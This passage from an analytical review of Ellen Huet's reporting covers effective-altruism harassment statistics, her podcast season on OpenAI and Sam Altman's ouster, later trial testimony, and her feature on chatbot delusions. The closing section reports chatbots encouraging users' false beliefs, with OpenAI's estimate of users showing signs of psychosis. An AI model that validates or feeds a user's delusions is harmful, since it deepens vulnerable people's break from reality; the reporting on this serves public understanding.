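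CEA has also tried to find out how common such experiences are. Low, Oak and Grabowski described a project that two of them had begun in December 2022, before either article appeared (*Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women*, 2023). The project included about 40 interviews, but Young could find nothing published from it (*EA sexual harassment*, 2026). In December 2023, Moss launched a separate survey on harassment at CEA's request (*Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment*, 2023). No results from the survey seem to be public.

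Young instead estimated a rate from older figures. CEA's complaints team handled 19 cases in 2021, of which he counted three to six as clearly sexual misconduct. In a community of 4,700 to 10,000 people, that is 0.03% to 0.13% a year. Harvard, Stanford and MIT receive reports at a rate of roughly 0.6% to 2% a year and formally investigate about 0.09% to 0.17%. He concluded that the evidence does not show effective altruism to be unusually bad.

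It doesn't show the opposite either. American universities have offices with a legal duty to take these reports, while many effective altruists may never have thought of telling CEA about something that happened at a party. Young himself mentioned that Durham University rose to around the top of the British rankings for reported sexual assault after it made reporting easier. If Huet's sources are right that people discouraged complaints, one would expect a low count.

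Fran replied that she would want to know the comparison rate for an event she was running, and that a very high or very low figure would matter. If her event were about average, she would mention that in the first paragraph of a memo and spend the rest on how to make the event safer.

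## The Foundering season on OpenAI and Sam Altman

In June 2024, fifteen months after the Businessweek feature, Huet returned to some of the same ideas in the fifth season of Foundering, the podcast she had started with the story of WeWork. The season tells the history of OpenAI in five episodes but focuses mostly on its chief executive, Sam Altman. Huet told Zitron (2024), in *Sam Altman Is Dangerous To Silicon Valley*, that she wanted listeners to consider whether they should trust Altman.

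### The five episodes

The first two episodes came out on 6 June. *OpenAI Part 1* (2024) follows Altman's rise through his friendships with powerful people in Silicon Valley. The most important was with Paul Graham, who ran the startup programme Y Combinator. Huet told Jamali (2024) in *The making of Sam Altman* that Graham took to Altman when Altman was 19 and later made him Y Combinator's president.

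*OpenAI Part2* (2024) covers the company's early years. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit lab working from a co-founder's flat, with Elon Musk pledging most of the money. Its staff built a robot hand and bots that played video games, and talked over lunch about saving humanity. The lab found its direction after Google researchers described the transformer, a new design for neural networks, in 2017. Huet credits the transformer with freeing AI from hand-labelled data, which isn't quite right, since researchers had already trained language models on raw text. A transformer processes all the words of a passage at once instead of one after another, which made it practical to train far bigger models on far more text. Training them cost more than a nonprofit could raise. Musk left in 2018 after failing to take control, and in 2019 Altman set up a for-profit arm and raised $1 billion from Microsoft.

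The third and fourth episodes contrast fears of human extinction with Altman's promises of abundance. The last episode, released on 27 June, is about the board's attempt to remove him.

Listeners mostly hear Altman in archive recordings of speeches, podcasts and conferences, several of them Bloomberg's own. The season also features Pieter Abbeel, an early OpenAI researcher; Reid Hoffman, a former board member; and Altman's sister. Bloomberg colleagues, chiefly Rachel Metz and Shirin Ghaffary, describe what they learned from their own reporting. Some of the most damaging claims come from unnamed sources, but much of the case against Altman is based on his public statements, so it is easier to check than Huet's work on OneTaste or the rationalists.

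### Do disaster stories serve the industry?

*OpenAI Part 3* (2024) explains the fear of extinction through people who felt it. Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, says on tape that he "really freaked out" when he saw what GPT-2, an early language model, could do. In 2021 he and six colleagues left and founded a rival, Anthropic. Amodei says they wanted an organisation that held to its safety principles from top to bottom. Huet infers that they didn't trust Altman, which is reasonable given that seven people left at once, but Amodei doesn't say so on tape.

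Qiaochu Yuan, who told Huet in 2023 how he dropped out of his doctorate, now talks about what drew people to the idea. He describes a "very boyish desire to be a hero" and the added appeal of becoming one by being clever.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist, thinks talk of AI doom is damaging because it takes time and effort away from addressing harms that AI already causes, such as discriminatory decisions, over-policing, exploited workers and stolen data. She also calls it a kind of advertising, because saying a system might destroy the world implies that it is very powerful.

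Huet ends the episode with a similar suggestion. She plays a 2015 clip in which Altman says that people would rather live near a coal plant than a nuclear one, although coal is far more dangerous, because they overrate dramatic risks and underrate slow ones. She says this may be why the AI industry has been telling disaster stories.

She may be right about the motive, but that doesn't affect whether the stories are true. People who sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, and fire is still a real danger. Bender herself says that many believers are sincere. Yuan certainly was, given how much he gave up. Amodei's sincerity is less clear because he left one AI company to start another.

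The comparison with nuclear power doesn't help much either. Altman could cite reactors' long safety record as evidence that people overrate their danger. Machines more capable than people have no such record, so nobody can yet say whether the public fears them too much.

Altman may have warned about AI to make his product sound powerful, or because he was honestly afraid of it. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He also told an audience, half joking, that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Huet says he dropped such talk as his profile rose. By 2023 he did usually say that AI would change society profoundly and mostly for the better, but he still gave warnings. That January he said the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and in May he signed a statement from the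 Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2019 OpenAI hired Patrick House, a neuroscientist and author, to write science fiction for it. House tells Huet that an apocalypse myth is a tried and tested way to motivate people.

Bender's claim about distraction could be true even if the danger of extinction is real. It depends on whether people who worry about extinction would otherwise spend their time and money addressing biased software, and Huet doesn't try to find out.

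She cites a British survey in which the share of people who saw AI as a top possible cause of human extinction more than doubled in the year after ChatGPT's release. By late 2026, the risk was much more widely discussed. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) described a surge of attention after a researcher left Anthropic warning of extinction. In November, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

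One statement in the season has dated badly. Huet told listeners that the industry was "still nowhere close" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person, and that OpenAI's best models only mimicked people, though she added that some experts expected AGI within a few years.

### Five days in November

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members and the power to fire Altman. In October 2023 one of them, the researcher Helen Toner, co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. *OpenAI Part 5* (2024) reports that Altman then lobbied other board members to remove her, telling some that colleagues agreed with him when they did not. According to one source, he said a board member wanted Toner gone when that person was on her side. OpenAI told Huet that this account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection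 of these conversations", but did not answer her list of questions about the episode.

On Friday 17 November, four board members told Altman on a video call that he was fired. They included Toner and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder. In a public statement, the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They had told Microsoft only minutes earlier, because they feared Altman would outmanoeuvre them if he heard of the plan. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and Altman's closest ally, from the board, and he resigned from the company.

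Investors and employees began pressing for Altman's return the next day. On Sunday the board named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. By Monday almost all of OpenAI's nearly 800 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Huet admires the loyalty but points out that the staff also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their shares and the crisis put the sale in doubt. By Tuesday night Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four people who had fired him were off the board.

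Hoffman, who had left the board early that year, blames the directors. On the podcast he says that three of the four had no real board experience, and that a competent board would have invited Brockman and listened to his objections. When Huet replies that some of them had served on other boards, Hoffman narrows his complaint to the boards of fast-growing technology companies. He was an early donor to OpenAI and a director of Microsoft, so he is not a neutral judge. Still, he has a point about how the directors acted, though that doesn't mean they were wrong about Altman. They had not prepared the staff, the investors or a successor, and they had no public answer when asked what Altman had lied about.

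As part of the deal for Altman's return, OpenAI hired a law firm to investigate. The company then announced that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman. Metz says the summary of the investigation essentially cleared Altman of wrongdoing. But OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot know what evidence the lawyers saw or how they weighed it. Toner and another ousted director, Tasha McCauley, responded that "deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

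### The case for "slippery"

Huet concludes near the end of the last episode that "Sam is slippery" and that when he says something, "you cannot be sure that he actually means it". On her website, she describes him as someone whose word can't always be trusted. She supports this judgment mainly by comparing Altman's public statements with what he or his company later did.

The obvious example is Altman's promise that the board could fire him, a point he liked to make. In 2019, in front of the whole staff, he asked Hoffman what Hoffman would do if Altman failed at his job. In June 2023 he told a Bloomberg conference, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." After the board fired him, he said at Davos that whoever has that power must be accountable too. Huet compares this to someone who asks to be held to account and then shouts that he didn't mean it like that.

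Strictly speaking, Altman kept this promise. The board could fire him and did, and he never said he wouldn't try to come back. By his own account, he considered returning only when board members called him the next morning. But he had offered the board's power to fire him as a reason to trust OpenAI, and he was CEO again five days after it did so. Listeners in 2023 would have been wrong to rely on the board's power, whether or not he meant what he said.

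Huet also accuses Altman of going back on his promises of transparency. In 2023 he said that people deserved as much time for questions as they wanted. At Davos, when Bloomberg's Brad Stone asked another OpenAI executive about the five days, Altman interrupted to ask whether they really wanted to spend their time on "the soap opera". Huet describes well his habit of making a question sound petty to avoid answering it, and how a board lost control of its chief executive is a serious question. But another of her examples, in which he brushes off a question about Musk, comes from a 2023 Bloomberg conference, which suggests that he was already avoiding questions in the year he promised to answer them.

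The evidence on openness is better because some of it is in writing. When OpenAI started, Altman said its technology would be "freely owned by the world" and open source, meaning anyone could use and change the code. Within months, Sutskever wrote in an internal email that it was "totally okay to not share the science" once the company got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was still the right approach for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Altman later described openness as making the technology available to everyone, which Huet points out is also true of Google Search. Asked about the change, OpenAI said its mission was the same "but our tactics have had to change".

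There can be good reasons to keep a powerful model's code private. OpenAI said it initially held back GPT-2 because it was worried about misuse, and Abbeel thinks the decision was caution, marketing or both. But the email shows that at least one founder expected the openness to be temporary while the company was using it to attract researchers. It is weaker evidence about Altman, since Sutskever wrote it.

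The comparison on poverty is the most personal and the least convincing. Altman has long supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, and has said "we just shouldn't have poverty in the world". In *OpenAI Part 4* (2024), his sister Annie, who has struggled to afford stable housing, says his help came with conditions such as sharing her bank statements. She showed Huet an email in which he set these out. In a later email, sent the day before a magazine published a profile that mentioned her, he apologised for not continuing to send her money unconditionally. She also says he offered in 2022 to buy a house for her to live in, and that she refused because it wouldn't have been in her name.

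Their mother replied for the family that they love Annie, have offered her money over the years and still do, and find it extremely hard to support her without making things worse. Huet admits that she doubted some unrelated things Annie told her, though emails, documents and people Annie had lived with supported parts of the story. Even if every detail is right, the comparison doesn't show that Altman is insincere about basic income. Many people would give strangers an unconditional pension and still worry about giving cash to a relative in trouble. Huet makes a stronger point when she says that Altman wants to end poverty through systems he would oversee, which would require the public to trust him a great deal.

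Huet judges Altman more generously than some people who praised her reporting. Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, suggested that Altman had risen without much technical ability. Huet said this probably wasn't fair, called Altman incredibly smart, and thought his special skill was making deals and finding the right person to help him. She also told Zitron that people had complained to her about Altman off the record and felt that speaking publicly was too risky, but listeners have no way to weigh those complaints.

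### What the witnesses said under oath

Musk sued OpenAI, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning its founding purpose as a nonprofit. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and some of the people who had removed Altman testified.

Sutskever's motives had been the season's biggest unanswered question. His testimony was about Altman's behaviour, though people online had guessed in November 2023 that he had glimpsed some frightening new AI. He said he had been thinking of removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, and had compiled evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The document ran to 52 pages. He also raised safety, saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building AGI safely.

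This changes the order of events in Huet's story. Part 5 opens with the quarrel over Toner's paper and later says the paper helped set everything off, although Huet also makes clear that the directors' distrust had built up over time. Sutskever said he had been considering the dismissal since 2022. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reported Toner's testimony that one starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his concerns, and that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause.

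Huet and Ghaffary had guessed that Sutskever changed sides because colleagues pressured him or because he could see he was losing. Sutskever told the court he did it to try to keep the company from being destroyed, which is compatible with both guesses. He also confirmed that, while Altman was gone, the remaining directors had discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. That might have put Amodei and the others who left OpenAI in 2021 in charge of it.

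Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, supported the season on an important point. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she accused Altman of "creating chaos" and said she was concerned about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Huet's sources said he had contradicted himself in this way in his calls about Toner. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributes the chaos to Musk, which is probably a slip, since Musk had left the board in 2018. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* that another witness, a former director, spoke of a "toxic culture of lying".

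Altman rejected all of this. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and criticised the way the board had removed him. He said there had been "misunderstandings", but "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Four former colleagues said much the same thing under oath, which is stronger evidence than anything in the podcast, but they aren't independent witnesses. Sutskever had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", and Toner and McCauley were on the board that asked for Sutskever's document. Sutskever now runs a competing AI company, which might give him a reason to hurt OpenAI, but he also told the court that he owned about $7 billion of OpenAI. The jury had to decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's original purpose, so a verdict either way wouldn't settle whether Altman lied to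 his board.

The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer also questioned Altman about a 2023 Senate hearing at which Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI but didn't mention an indirect interest. In the podcast, Huet had treated his lack of equity as a fact and thought he was being "somewhat earnest" about it. She was sceptical of what he wanted people to conclude from the claim, but she could have examined whether it was complete.

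The trial also made Hoffman's criticism of the directors look stronger. Sutskever had written them 52 pages of evidence, yet they gave the staff and the public almost none of it.

Other reporters have continued to examine Huet's question of whether Altman can be trusted. In 2026 the New Yorker published an article of about 18,000 words on the subject, and the newsletter writer Zvi summed it up as "No trust" in *OpenAI #16*.

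### Chatbots and delusions

Huet's best-known AI story since the podcast is "The Chatbot Delusions", a Businessweek feature about a harm that was already happening. She and Metz spent two months talking to nearly twenty people who had lost touch with reality after using chatbots, or whose relatives had. Many had never spoken about it publicly. The reporters also looked at how the large AI companies were responding. The online version includes excerpts from people's chats, according to Online Journalism Awards' *The Chatbot Delusions*, which lists the feature as a finalist.

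The excerpts matter because someone recovering from a delusion may misremember the conversation. A chat log contains what the person and the chatbot wrote, so it can show whether the chatbot encouraged a false belief, though not whether the person would have become ill without it.

OpenAI already had warnings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that in March 2025 Altman and other executives received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

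Twenty interviews can't show how common such delusions are. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. Altman said that month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the estimate comes to at least 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT made ill. Among so many users, many would have had psychosis or mania anyway, and some may have turned to the chatbot because they were already unwell.
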